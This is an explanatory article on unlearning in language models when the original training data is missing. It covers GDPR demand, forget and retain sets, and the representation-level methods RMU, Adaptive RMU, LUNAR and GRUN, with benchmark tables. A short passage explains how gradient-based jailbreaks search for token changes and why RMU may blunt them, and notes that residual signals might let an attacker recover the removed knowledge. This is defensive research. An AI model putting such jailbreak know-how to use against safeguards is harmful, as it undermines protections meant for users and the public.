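# Unlearning in language models without the original training data, by changing hidden representations

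## Unlearning and the problem of missing training data

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that knowledge might be a private person's address, the lyrics of a song, or laboratory know-how that would help someone build a weapon. Unlearning changes the model itself. A company can also use a filter to block such answers before they reach the user, but anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

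Most unlearning methods start with the texts from which the model learned the unwanted knowledge, but the people who want to remove that knowledge often do not have those texts. Some recent methods need much less, in the extreme case a person's name and a small set of prompts. They act on the numbers the network computes internally, whereas older methods act on the words it produces.

Part of the demand for unlearning comes from European data-protection law, which requires whoever controls personal data to erase it on request when one of several grounds applies (*Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the GDPR). How far this duty extends to trained models is disputed. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) cites a legal analysis according to which a person may demand full retraining. Under the French regulator's guidance, CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating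 the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, disproportionate cost can count against such a demand.

### What the weights hold

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The procedure splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next token. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the token that comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. Training keeps no index of facts. A sentence about someone's birthplace changes a great many weights slightly, and sentences about other people then change the same weights again.

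*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that a training example cannot be deleted from a model's weights the way a row can be deleted from a database, because nobody can identify the part of the model that holds it. What a model stores also differs from what was in its training data. A model may fail to memorise a record that it saw many times, and it may produce a correct detail that it never saw by inferring it from similar cases. Grasshoff and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to know what a model has stored must examine the model, because the training data is not enough to determine this.

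The most thorough way to remove a text's influence is to delete it from the dataset and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call retraining the "gold standard" because text left out of the training data cannot influence the new model's weights. It is also very expensive. Epoch AI estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. That sum covers several models, so one run costs less, and a company could handle many deletion requests in a single run. Even so, no company retrains a frontier model for one person's request.

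Some schemes offer the same guarantee as full retraining with less computation. They split the training data into parts, save intermediate copies of the model, and retrain only from the last copy saved before training on the unwanted text. A developer has to set this up before training begins, so it doesn't help with a finished model. Like full retraining, these schemes also need the training data.

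Retraining can also fail to keep a model from producing deleted information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any document containing a certain phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned a lot about phone numbers. They describe a worse case with medical information, in which a model trained on data about many people similar to the one who asked for deletion combines what it learned from them with details in a user's prompt and infers that person's state of health.

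Unlearning can aim at suppression or removal. Suppression stops knowledge from appearing in the model's answers. Removal means that nobody can recover the knowledge, whether by clever prompting, by inspecting the model's internals, or by a relearning test, which is a brief round of further training to see how much of the lost knowledge returns. Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for eliminating the effect of particular training data on the weights, and they say most methods for generative models attempt only suppression. Their definition is hard to apply when nobody knows which data the model learned the knowledge from. Recoverability can at least be tested, although a failed attempt is evidence only that similar attempts would fail.

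### Forget sets, retain sets and the place of the training signal

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, which starts with a model trained on a dataset D. The part of D to be deleted is the forget set F, and the rest is the retain set. Ideally, the model after unlearning behaves like one trained only on the retain set. For language models, this usually cannot be checked because no retrained model exists to compare with.

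In practice the two terms are used more loosely. The forget set is any collection of texts or questions that contains the knowledge to be removed. The retain set is a sample of texts or questions, usually small, that the method uses to keep the model's other knowledge unchanged. It may contain neighbouring knowledge, meaning facts close to the target that the model should keep (such as the content of other books by the same author), as well as general knowledge unrelated to the target.

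Output-level methods compute their training signal from the model's answers or word probabilities. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget-set answers less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers their probability, but measures it against a frozen copy of the original model, which limits how far the weights move. Refusal tuning trains the model to respond to forget-set questions with a refusal or "I don't know".

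A representation-level method computes its signal from the hidden states inside the network. For every token of a text, each layer produces a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, which the next layer takes as its input. This vector is the token's hidden state, also called an activation or a representation. Hidden states exist only while the model is processing a text, whereas the weights persist. A representation-level method usually picks a layer, compares the hidden states that a certain kind of prompt produces there with some target, and adjusts the weights until such prompts produce hidden states nearer the target. Some methods leave the weights alone and alter the hidden states each time the model runs.

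This difference matters when the original training data is missing. Gradient ascent and NPO need the text of the unwanted answer because they lower its probability. A representation-level method needs prompts that bring up the topic and a target for the hidden states, and developers may be able to construct both without knowing any facts about the topic. The contrast is not absolute, since refusal tuning can also work with questions alone.

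### Why the original data are out of reach

The simplest reason training data is missing is that developers do not publish it. Qiu and colleagues call this a major obstacle to research on unlearning, and *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), a study of outdated programming knowledge in language models, adds that many corpora are disclosed only in part. Companies face the same problem. A firm may download a model, train it further on its own documents and offer it to customers, who send their deletion requests to that firm even though it never had the original corpus. Grasshoff and colleagues describe long chains of such companies, in which each typically knows only the companies next to it.

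Even the original developer may no longer have the data, because a licence has expired or because the developer has already deleted a person's records at their request. Even when the data is available, building a forget set of medical records means retrieving the records, storing them again and running them through a training pipeline. In *Less is More*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this second exposure as a privacy risk in itself and as a main argument for doing without the original corpus.

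Unlearning would still be difficult with full access to the training corpus, because one piece of knowledge appears in many places. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched a training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching passages in at least 147 documents. Most of the examples they show come from places where nobody would look for lyrics, such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob, and a restaurant review that uses the chorus in a passage about a sandwich. Runs of five words that also occur in the corpus cover 94.2% of the song, and runs of 25 words cover 56.4%. These counts are low, because a change in capitalisation or spacing is enough to prevent a match. Some of the matching text can even be older than the work itself. A recent song by The Weeknd came out after the corpus was complete, but runs of seven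 words that also occur in the corpus cover about a fifth of it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues then tried to build forget sets by search. For each of six models, they picked 50 songs and books that the model could partly recite, gathered related passages from a corpus by keyword search, and unlearned them with a simplified version of NPO. On average, the number of passages the model could recite fell by 21.4% for the chosen works and by 23.4% for other works. When they unlearned the target passages themselves, the models almost stopped reciting them but also lost much of their ability to recite other works, and some models lost general abilities. This output-level method relied on a searchable corpus, which most people who want something unlearned will not have.

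### Three degrees of access

Without the original data, an unlearning method has to start from a substitute. The substitutes differ in how much they say about the target.

Proxy text is text on the target topic, collected from other sources to stand in for the missing training data. It is fairly easy to find for a subject such as virology, because there are many papers and textbooks and the aim is to weaken the model's knowledge of the whole field, regardless of which documents taught it. If the target is a private individual, there may be no proxy text to collect.

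When the forget or retain data is missing, a language model can generate synthetic text to replace it. The obvious model to use is the one about to undergo unlearning, since it already contains the knowledge. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompt this model with questions about a person, split its answers into subject-relation-object statements, and then prompt it again for missing details. They keep only the statements that the model produces consistently across repeated prompts. They deliberately include consistent errors, because a false statement that the model regularly produces about a person is also worth unlearning.

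The most limited form of access is a name plus reference prompts. The name is the anchor, the string that identifies the target in a prompt. The reference prompts are a small set of prompts that already make the model refuse or say it does not know, and they provide examples of its hidden states when it does so. Geometric Unlearning, by Tan and colleagues, works this way. It also uses generated prompts, so the distinction between synthetic text and a bare name is not entirely sharp. But these prompts put the name in generic contexts, such as a request for a biography, and need not contain any facts about the person.

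Kim and colleagues also measured how much harm a bad substitute does. They used TOFU, a test bed of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers first train a model on these authors and then try to make it forget some of them, so they know exactly what the model learned and when. For each of 20 authors, Kim and colleagues took 15 questions and split them into three groups of five. The model learned the answers to two of the groups. The unlearning request covered one of these two, and in a second version of the experiment it also covered the third group, which the model had never seen. They used plain gradient ascent for the unlearning, with nothing to protect other knowledge.

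| Average probability of the correct answer | Before unlearning | Request names only learned facts | Request also names facts never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned facts missing from the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

A request to forget five facts about a person did not carry over to five other facts the model had learned about the same person. Those faded about as much as facts about unrelated authors did. Padding the request with facts that the model had never learned hardly improved the forgetting (0.312 to 0.292) and did much more damage to what the model knew about everyone else (0.658 to 0.412).

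Kim and colleagues explain this geometrically. The gradient on a set of texts is the direction in weight space that raises the loss, a measure of error, fastest. To a first approximation, one step of gradient ascent on a forget set F changes the loss on another set D by η⟨g_F, g_D⟩, the step size η times the overlap between the two gradients. The overlap with the gradient on other authors was small for facts the model had memorised and much larger for facts it had never seen. Presumably the model had no specific memory of the unseen facts to undo, so the update changed whatever it uses to answer questions of that type.

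Gradient ascent without a retain set is among the crudest methods available, and better ones should do less damage. The result is still a reason for caution whenever substitute data is used. Without access to the training data, people cannot tell which facts the model learned, so they will tend to make both mistakes at once.

### The other test beds

UnlearnPII tests whether personally identifiable information can still be extracted from a model after unlearning. As with TOFU, the model must first learn the benchmark's records. RWKU covers 200 famous people whom the model already knows from its original training, and includes no forget set or retain set from that training. WMDP contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, along with papers and passages that serve as proxy text.

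Teaching the model first guarantees that there is something to forget, but, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* notes, the extra training also changes what the model knew before. A fact learned in a short, recent round of training may also be easier to remove than one learned from hundreds of scattered documents. RWKU and WMDP skip this training and come closer to real requests, but nobody can say for certain where the model's knowledge came from. A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing.

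"Without the original data" also has a restricted meaning on TOFU and UnlearnPII, where researchers withhold the data from the unlearning method but need them to score the result. Forgetting scores are usually reported alongside model utility, a combined score for what the model can still do outside the forget set. In TOFU, model utility is calculated from questions about the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general knowledge.

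### Directions and projections

Representation-level methods treat a hidden state as an arrow in space, and much of what they do is measure how far that arrow extends in some direction. In two dimensions, for example, a hidden state might be the arrow from the origin to h = (2, 1), and the direction might be v = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length one. Multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is how far h extends along v. The projection of h on v is the arrow of that length in the direction of v, which is 2v = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v.

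Subtracting the projection onto v from a hidden state leaves no component along v. Adding a multiple of v moves the state further in that direction. A vector that researchers add or remove to change a model's behaviour is called a steering vector. For several perpendicular directions v₁ to vₖ, the projection is the sum of the projections onto each one, and the set of all points that these directions can reach is a subspace. When k = 2, the hidden state is like an arrow in the air of a room, the subspace is the floor, and the projection is the arrow's shadow on the floor. In a real model, the hidden space has thousands of dimensions and the subspace may have only a few.

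This approach is useful only if the directions correspond to something the model does. Tan and colleagues, whose method depends on this assumption, collect two lines of evidence for it. In the first, researchers train a very simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states a model has computed by the end of a prompt, before it starts to answer. Such probes can predict how long the answer will be, which option the model will pick in a multiple-choice question, and something about how confident it is. In the second, researchers add or subtract a small component along a direction while the model is running, which changes its behaviour, for example by making its text less toxic or giving it a different persona. The studies they cite include "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" (Arditi et al., 2024).

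The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes. A change in behaviour after an intervention shows that the direction has an effect, whereas a probe can pick up information in the hidden states that the rest of the network never uses. Most of these findings, though, concern broad traits of an answer, such as its tone or whether the model answers at all. Tan and colleagues go further with the working assumption that what a model knows about one particular person also lies along a few directions of its own, which they call a "useful geometric prior". If the assumption is wrong, a method can still turn the hidden states toward refusal whenever the person's name comes up, but leave the facts about the person in the weights.

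## Pushing hidden states toward a random direction

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model until any text on an unwanted topic produces hidden states near one arbitrary point, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. It does not require finding a direction that represents a piece of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with the WMDP questions, and several later methods are variants of RMU.

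Li and colleagues first used a steering vector meant to push the model toward ignorance. They computed it by taking the model's hidden states for the prompt "You are a novice at penetration testing" and subtracting those for "You are an expert at penetration testing". Further experiments showed that the forgetting came from increasing the norm of the hidden states, and that the direction hardly mattered. When they replaced this vector with a random one of the same norm, the method worked as well as before.

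### The training procedure

RMU starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen and the other undergoes training. The developer picks a layer ℓ and draws a random vector u of length one. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* points out, u then stays the same throughout training. A number c sets the length of the push, so c·u is the target for every hidden state that forget text produces at layer ℓ. On retain text, the target is whatever the frozen copy computes. Training minimises a loss L with one term for each kind of text:

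L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the trained model's hidden state at layer ℓ for token t during training, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's hidden state for the same token. The double bars with the exponent mean a vector's squared length, the sum of its squared coordinates. The weight α sets how much a change on retain text counts against progress on forget text.

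Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, u = (0.6, 0.8), c = 5 and α = 100. The target for forget text is then (3, 4). Before training, a forget token has the hidden state (2, 1), and its squared distance from the target is 1² + 3² = 10. The two copies of the model are identical at this point, so the retain term is zero and L = 10. Suppose an update moves the forget token to (2.5, 2.5) and a retain token from (1, 2) to (1.1, 1.9). The forget term falls to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, the retain term rises to 100 × 0.02 = 2, and L drops to 4.5. Another update might move the forget token exactly to the target but the retain token to (1.3, 2.4). The forget term would then be zero, but the retain term would be 100 × 0.25 = 25, so L would be higher than it was before training.

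Li and colleagues found that they could change the weights of just three layers, ℓ and the two before it, which saves a lot of memory. Within those layers they trained only the MLPs, the blocks that process each token separately, because they think a model encodes knowledge there. To unlearn two topics, they alternated between one update on biology and one on computer security.

The random direction always comes from a small part of the space, so "arbitrary" would describe it better. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) specifies that each coordinate of u is drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so none is negative. Two such vectors with thousands of coordinates are about 41 degrees apart, whereas two directions drawn evenly from the whole space would be almost perpendicular.

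### What RMU needs, and what it achieved in 2024

RMU needs text that stands in for the original training data. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers from the PubMed database. For computer security, they searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "firewall bypass", and had another language model discard passages without detailed offensive content. The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Some of this text may well have been in the models' training data, but RMU doesn't require knowing which.

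Li and colleagues did not train on the WMDP questions, but the biology papers in their forget set were the ones experts had used to write the questions. The forget set was therefore closer to the test than a fresh sample of virology papers would have been. Better evidence that forgetting spread beyond the exact test comes from 122 biology questions that they withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on those was similar to accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

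The results below are percentages of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. All the questions have four options, so guessing yields about 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

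On Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues also tried three older methods, LLMU, SCRUB and SSD. SCRUB lowered biology accuracy the most, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered MMLU accuracy by seven points. It may have done poorly partly because most of the relevant training samples were unavailable. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which SCRUB did badly whenever this was the case.

The small overall loss on MMLU includes a large loss on questions close to the unlearning target. Zephyr's accuracy on the virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly the level of guessing, while college biology lost only five points. Wikitext contains little text that would preserve the model's knowledge of introductory virology.

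For these results, Li and colleagues searched for a good layer and chose layer 7 for Zephyr and Mixtral and layer 15 for Yi. They set the push c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two. This 46-fold difference presumably reflects a property of the models, which Dang and colleagues identified as the length of the hidden states.

### Why the model loses confidence

The later layers receive information about a text only through the hidden states at layer ℓ. If every token of every forget text produced exactly c·u there, the later layers could not distinguish a question about anthrax from one about influenza.

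Dang and colleagues turn this into a short derivation. Let g be the computation that the layers after ℓ perform, and W the matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. They assume that unlearning has worked, so that a forget token's hidden state is c·u + ε, where ε is a small random error with variance η in each coordinate. For a small error, the later layers behave almost linearly:

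W g(c·u + ε) ≈ W g(c·u) + W J ε

J is the matrix of derivatives of g at c·u, and describes how a small change in the hidden state affects the last layer. The first term on the right is the same for every forget prompt, so the only variation comes from the second term, which is noise. The logits therefore follow a normal distribution with mean W g(c·u) and covariance η W J Jᵀ Wᵀ, neither of which depends on what the user asked.

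This shows that the model's answer should be unrelated to the question, but not that the model becomes less confident, because W g(c·u) could in principle give one token a very high score every time. To test whether confidence falls, Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and computer security, let it generate 30 tokens for each, and recorded the highest logit at every token. After RMU, these maximum logits clustered around a lower value than in the original model. In practice, then, the scrambled input leaves no candidate for the next token clearly ahead of the others, and the model produces wrong answers or nonsense.

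Some jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, are found by calculating which token changes would make a forbidden answer more likely. If, as assumed above, the hidden states are at c·u whatever the prompt contains, this calculation gives values near zero and doesn't show the attacker which changes would help.

The derivation's weak point is that Dang and colleagues treat ε as pure noise. After real training, the remaining differences between hidden states may still carry information about the prompt, which a later layer or a determined attacker could amplify. The derivation cannot establish whether they do, and internal tests of RMU models have given conflicting results.

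### Why a fixed push fails in later layers

Dang and colleagues next tested how large c should be by raising it from 1 to 10 at layer 7 of Zephyr and measuring the angle between u and the hidden states on forget text. Training barely turned the hidden states toward u when c was small, but aligned nearly all of them with u when c was large. Accuracy on WMDP fell further as c grew, but so did accuracy on MMLU. They also derived a formula linking c to this alignment by finding the c that disturbs the later layers least. That is an odd aim for unlearning, and the measurements are more convincing.

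They then kept c at 6.5 and varied the target layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and largely failed from layer 11 on. The lengths of the hidden states explain this. In the early layers, hidden states on forget text start out shorter than the target vector, whose length is 6.5, and grow close to that length during training. In the later layers, they are already longer than the target, and training left their length unchanged and the forget term high.

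Dang and colleagues observed this but did not derive it. A likely explanation is that a hidden state is a running sum to which each layer adds. The three layers that RMU trains can fairly easily add one large vector to every forget token, but to reach a short target they would have to cancel what earlier layers had added, which differs from token to token.

Dang and colleagues added a fixed amount of noise to the average hidden state on forget text and calculated the relative change in each later layer's output. In three unmodified models, the change was smaller in deeper layers. A push that disrupts an early layer may therefore have little effect on later ones.

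### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU as a remedy. It replaces the constant c with β‖h₀‖, which is β times the length of the hidden state in the frozen model. The forget term becomes ‖h − β‖h₀‖u‖², and the retain term stays the same.

In the two-dimensional example, the forget token's hidden state (2, 1) has length 2.24. With β = 5, the value Dang and colleagues used for their reported results, its target has length 11.2. A token in a later layer might have the hidden state (20, 10), with length 22.4. Under plain RMU with c = 5, training would have to shrink this state to less than a quarter of its length. Under Adaptive RMU, its target has length 112, so training pushes both states toward five times their original length. The developer still has to choose β by trial, but no longer has to search for a new c at every layer.

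On Zephyr-7B, biology accuracy averaged 13.1 points lower with Adaptive RMU than with plain RMU over layers 3 to 10, and 15.6 points lower over layers 11 to 31. Computer security accuracy averaged 3.6 and 9.6 points lower. At layer 7, where plain RMU already works, the gain means little because both methods bring biology accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing (23.7% with Adaptive RMU and 28.8% with plain RMU). Adaptive RMU also had lower MMLU accuracy, at 55.0% instead of 56.8%.

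Dang and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models, one layer at a time. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP biology, then on MMLU.

| Target layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
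| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 25 | 39.2 / 59.4 | 69.6 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 58.6 |
| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Layer 7 works in all three models and layer 31 in none, but results for the layers in between are erratic. In Yi-6B, biology accuracy was about 26% with layer 7 or layer 9 as the target but 63.3% with layer 8. In Mistral-7B, a push at layer 11 severely damaged general knowledge. Scaling the push to the length of the hidden state makes more layers usable, but some still fail, so something besides length must affect the results. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) also advises against deep layers, because RMU became unstable there in its gradient analysis, and recommends middle layers as the default.

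A target scaled to the length of the hidden states can still fail. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models invented facts, so the original data was available, and then applied RMU with a target 3.5 times as long as the average hidden state. On Qwen3-0.6B, RMU only just met Kaleem's conditions for forgetting without too much damage. On GPT-2 Small, it failed in all three configurations. The model's predictions of ordinary text deteriorated beyond Kaleem's limit while the model still answered at least 99% of the questions about the unwanted facts correctly.

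### The choice of retain text

Li and colleagues found that RMU forgot more when the retain set was Wikitext, whose content is plainly different from the forget set, than when it was the general biology papers and ordinary programming material they had collected. Such neighbouring text is the obvious choice for protecting neighbouring knowledge. Dang and colleagues tried it with Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B. Biology accuracy stayed at 62% or higher for 26 of the 29 target layers. It fell at the other three, but MMLU accuracy also fell there, to between 29% and 39%.

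They attribute the problem to overlapping vocabulary. On average, about a fifth of the words in a biology retain document also occurred in a given forget document, and for computer security the share was over a quarter. The two terms of the loss then pull similar hidden states toward different targets. RMU evidently needs forget and retain texts that the model can easily distinguish, which is a problem for anyone who wants to remove one fact and keep related ones.

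A distant retain set can fail to preserve other knowledge when the target is broad. Dang and colleagues used textbook passages as proxy text to make Zephyr-7B forget economics, law and physics, again with Wikitext as the retain set. At layer 7, accuracy in economics fell from 58.0% to 27.0%, but accuracy in the remaining MMLU subjects also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%.

Some later variants keep the loss but replace the random vector. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the original method for pushing all features of the hidden state alike, and weights the push by each feature's importance to the forget text. The target can also be a vector that represents a concept, which changes the model's behaviour beyond forgetting. When *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) used a direction associated with truthfulness, the unlearned models scored higher on a test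 of truthful answers.

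## Pushing hidden states toward refusal or ignorance

After RMU, a model answers questions about the unwanted topic with errors or nonsense. That may be acceptable when the topic is bioweapons, but someone asking about a patient or a contract could mistake an invented answer for a true one. Admitting ignorance is a better response, and chat models already do this when they know nothing about a topic. Some prompts therefore produce hidden states that lead to "I don't know" or a refusal, and an unlearning method can steer the model toward those states instead of a random point.

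*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUNAR, a method based on this idea. In one example, a model has learned the details of a fictitious contract and is asked for its date after unlearning. The model gives a wrong date after NPO and a string of meaningless characters after RMU. After LUNAR, it replies "I cannot determine the effective date of the contract" and names the two companies involved.

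### The redirection vector

LUNAR starts with forget prompts, which are questions about the target, and reference prompts. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of reference prompts, both unrelated to the target: harmful requests that the model refuses, and 200 questions about invented things, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called "ftszeqohwq".

The developer runs the model on both sets and averages the hidden states at a chosen layer. The difference between the averages is the redirection vector r:

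r = mean of h₀ over reference prompts − mean of h₀ over forget prompts

As before, h₀ is a hidden state in the original model. The target is h₀ + r for a forget token and h₀ for a retain token, so the hidden states of retain tokens should stay the same. This calculation doesn't require the answers to the forget questions.

Suppose the hidden states average (2, 1) for the forget prompts and (−1, 3) for the reference prompts, so r = (−3, 2). A forget token at (2.5, 0.5) then has the target (−0.5, 2.5), and another at (1.5, 1.5) has the target (−1.5, 3.5). RMU would send both tokens to the same point, but LUNAR adds r to both, which preserves the difference between them. The later layers still receive information about which question the user asked, so the reply can mention the right companies. Any information about the answer already in the hidden states may also survive the shift. LUNAR depends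 on the later layers responding to the shifted states with a refusal.

### Training a single matrix

Each MLP block expands a token's vector, applies a nonlinear function, and then uses a matrix called the down-projection to shrink the result to its original size. LUNAR normally trains only this matrix, in one layer, to minimise the average squared distance between the hidden states and their targets. Everything before the matrix stays frozen, so its inputs do not change during training, and the task becomes an ordinary linear regression. If H contains the inputs for all forget and retain tokens and A the desired outputs, the best matrix is

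W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. Inverting such a large matrix is expensive, so Shen and colleagues use gradient descent in practice. The problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which training could get stuck. A good solution still requires forget and retain tokens to produce sufficiently different inputs, because a linear map cannot move one group and leave a nearly identical one in place.

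To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues generate answers to the forget questions using each candidate layer and convert them into sentence embeddings, vectors that represent meaning. They measure how similar the answers are to good admissions of ignorance (s₁) and to replies that give an irrelevant reason, such as that the question is dangerous (s₂), then pick the layer with the largest s₁ − s₂. Subtracting s₂ prevents a model steered with harmful reference prompts from responding to a question about a T-shirt contract as if it were dangerous. This selected layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 16 in Llama3-8B, well above layer 7, which is typical for RMU.

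### What LUNAR achieves

Shen and colleagues tested LUNAR on TOFU and on PISTOL, a set of 20 fictitious contracts with 20 questions about each. They trained models on each full dataset and then made them unlearn one author or one contract, using all the questions about it and an equal number of retain questions, so these tests used the original data. The scores below, for Llama2-7B, are the share of words in the correct answer that also occur in the model's answer.

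| Method | Forgotten contract | Other contracts | Forgotten author | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the target | 0.341 | 1.000 | 0.317 | 0.987 |
| NPO | 0.380 | 0.882 | 0.312 | 0.881 |
| Refusal tuning (DPO) | 0.200 | 0.890 | 0.080 | 0.871 |
| RMU | 0.575 | 0.885 | 0.615 | 0.797 |
| LUNAR | 0.007 | 0.922 | 0.109 | 0.898 |

LUNAR does much better than the other methods on contracts. On authors it is roughly level with refusal tuning, which forgets slightly more but retains slightly less. RMU does badly on both, and tuning its settings didn't fix this. Shen and colleagues tried 25 combinations of push length and retain weight on Llama2-7B, and the one that forgot most (0.080) also cut the score on retained questions to 0.508. LUNAR's advantage over RMU doesn't prove that pushing hidden states toward refusal works better than pushing them toward a random point, because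 the two methods also work in different layers.

LUNAR scores lower on the forgotten contract than a model retrained without it, which gets about a third of the words right because it guesses in the usual format. Shen and colleagues treat zero overlap as ideal, which favours refusals over plausible guesses. They argue that an unlearned model should admit ignorance because a model that had never seen the data would do so, but their own retrained model mostly did not. Its answers scored 0.355 for similarity to an admission of ignorance, compared with 0.353 after gradient ascent and 0.677 for LUNAR. Presumably, training on the other contracts had taught it to answer every question of this type. LUNAR thus makes the model respond like the chat model before it was trained on any contracts. That is arguably what users want, but it differs from the usual definition of successful unlearning.

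Shen and colleagues also tested LUNAR on common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, which is closer to unlearning without the original training data. Five models had learned these facts in their original training, and the researchers had only questions about the facts, not the data itself. After LUNAR, all five models' answers had zero overlap with the correct answers. The score on retained facts was at least 0.976 in four models and 0.859 in Gemma-7B. Both kinds of reference prompts worked.

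LUNAR has given worse results on larger requests. In *Nullify*, Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to unlearn ten or twenty TOFU authors. The answer overlap for the remaining authors fell from 0.98 to 0.69 with ten and 0.53 with twenty. On a collection of news articles, LUNAR reduced a measure of unwanted knowledge only from 0.63 to 0.55, while a retrained model scored 0.33. Zhai and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it as well as its developers would have. Still, it is plausible that larger requests are harder for LUNAR, because a single average has to represent more varied prompts and a single matrix has to separate them from everything else.

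### Specifying the target by its embedding

LUNAR still needs questions about the target. *Align-then-Unlearn* (Spohn, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) describes the target with an embedding instead. It first adds a small module to the language model and trains the module to predict an embedding of the upcoming text. It then fine-tunes the language model to make these predictions less similar to the embedding of the unwanted concept.

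An embedding can represent a name or a short description, so the developer can specify the target without including the facts to be unlearned. Fine-tuning still needs input text, and it can have little effect unless some of that text leads the model toward the concept. Spohn and colleagues report effective removal with little loss of general ability, but these were initial results presented at a workshop.

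Align-then-Unlearn moves predictions away from a concept but not toward any particular alternative, so nothing in the method specifically leads the model to admit ignorance. Like LUNAR, it changes the model's weights.

### Steering only when the topic comes up

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and add a vector to the hidden states each time the model runs. Doing this on every prompt disrupts unrelated answers too, so several methods add a gate, which detects whether a prompt concerns the target and turns the intervention on only if it does.

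In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues argue that ordinary unlearning already produces something like a gate. They taught models about some TOFU authors, then tried to remove part of this knowledge with two output-level methods, NPO and a form of gradient ascent that also trains on retain data. Afterwards, the hidden states for questions about the forgotten authors formed a distinct cluster. If the knowledge had gone, they should have resembled the hidden states for authors the models had never seen. The models also became worse at answering an ordinary question, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, when it was combined with a question about a forgotten author. They had apparently learned to recognise the forgotten authors and suppress answers about them.

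Their method, Gated Representation Unlearning (GRUN), makes these two steps explicit. It changes the hidden state of the last token in the prompt at three of the later layers:

h′ = h + g(h)·φ(h)

The gate g(h) is a small trained classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1. The correction φ(h) is a trained linear adjustment that can move h along only a few directions, four in the experiments. Training combines an existing unlearning loss, such as NPO, refusal tuning or RMU, with a second loss that trains the gate to distinguish forget text from retain text. The added parts are less than 0.05% of the model's size.

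When the task was to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, GRUN with refusal tuning made Llama 3.1 forget as much as ordinary refusal tuning did, but raised the average score on other questions from 0.672 to 0.905. Training took 0.08 GPU-hours instead of 1.65. With RMU as the loss, GRUN lowered accuracy on WMDP biology to 37.2%, compared with 49.4% for plain RMU, at about the same level of general knowledge. On Mistral, plain RMU made the model forget slightly more.

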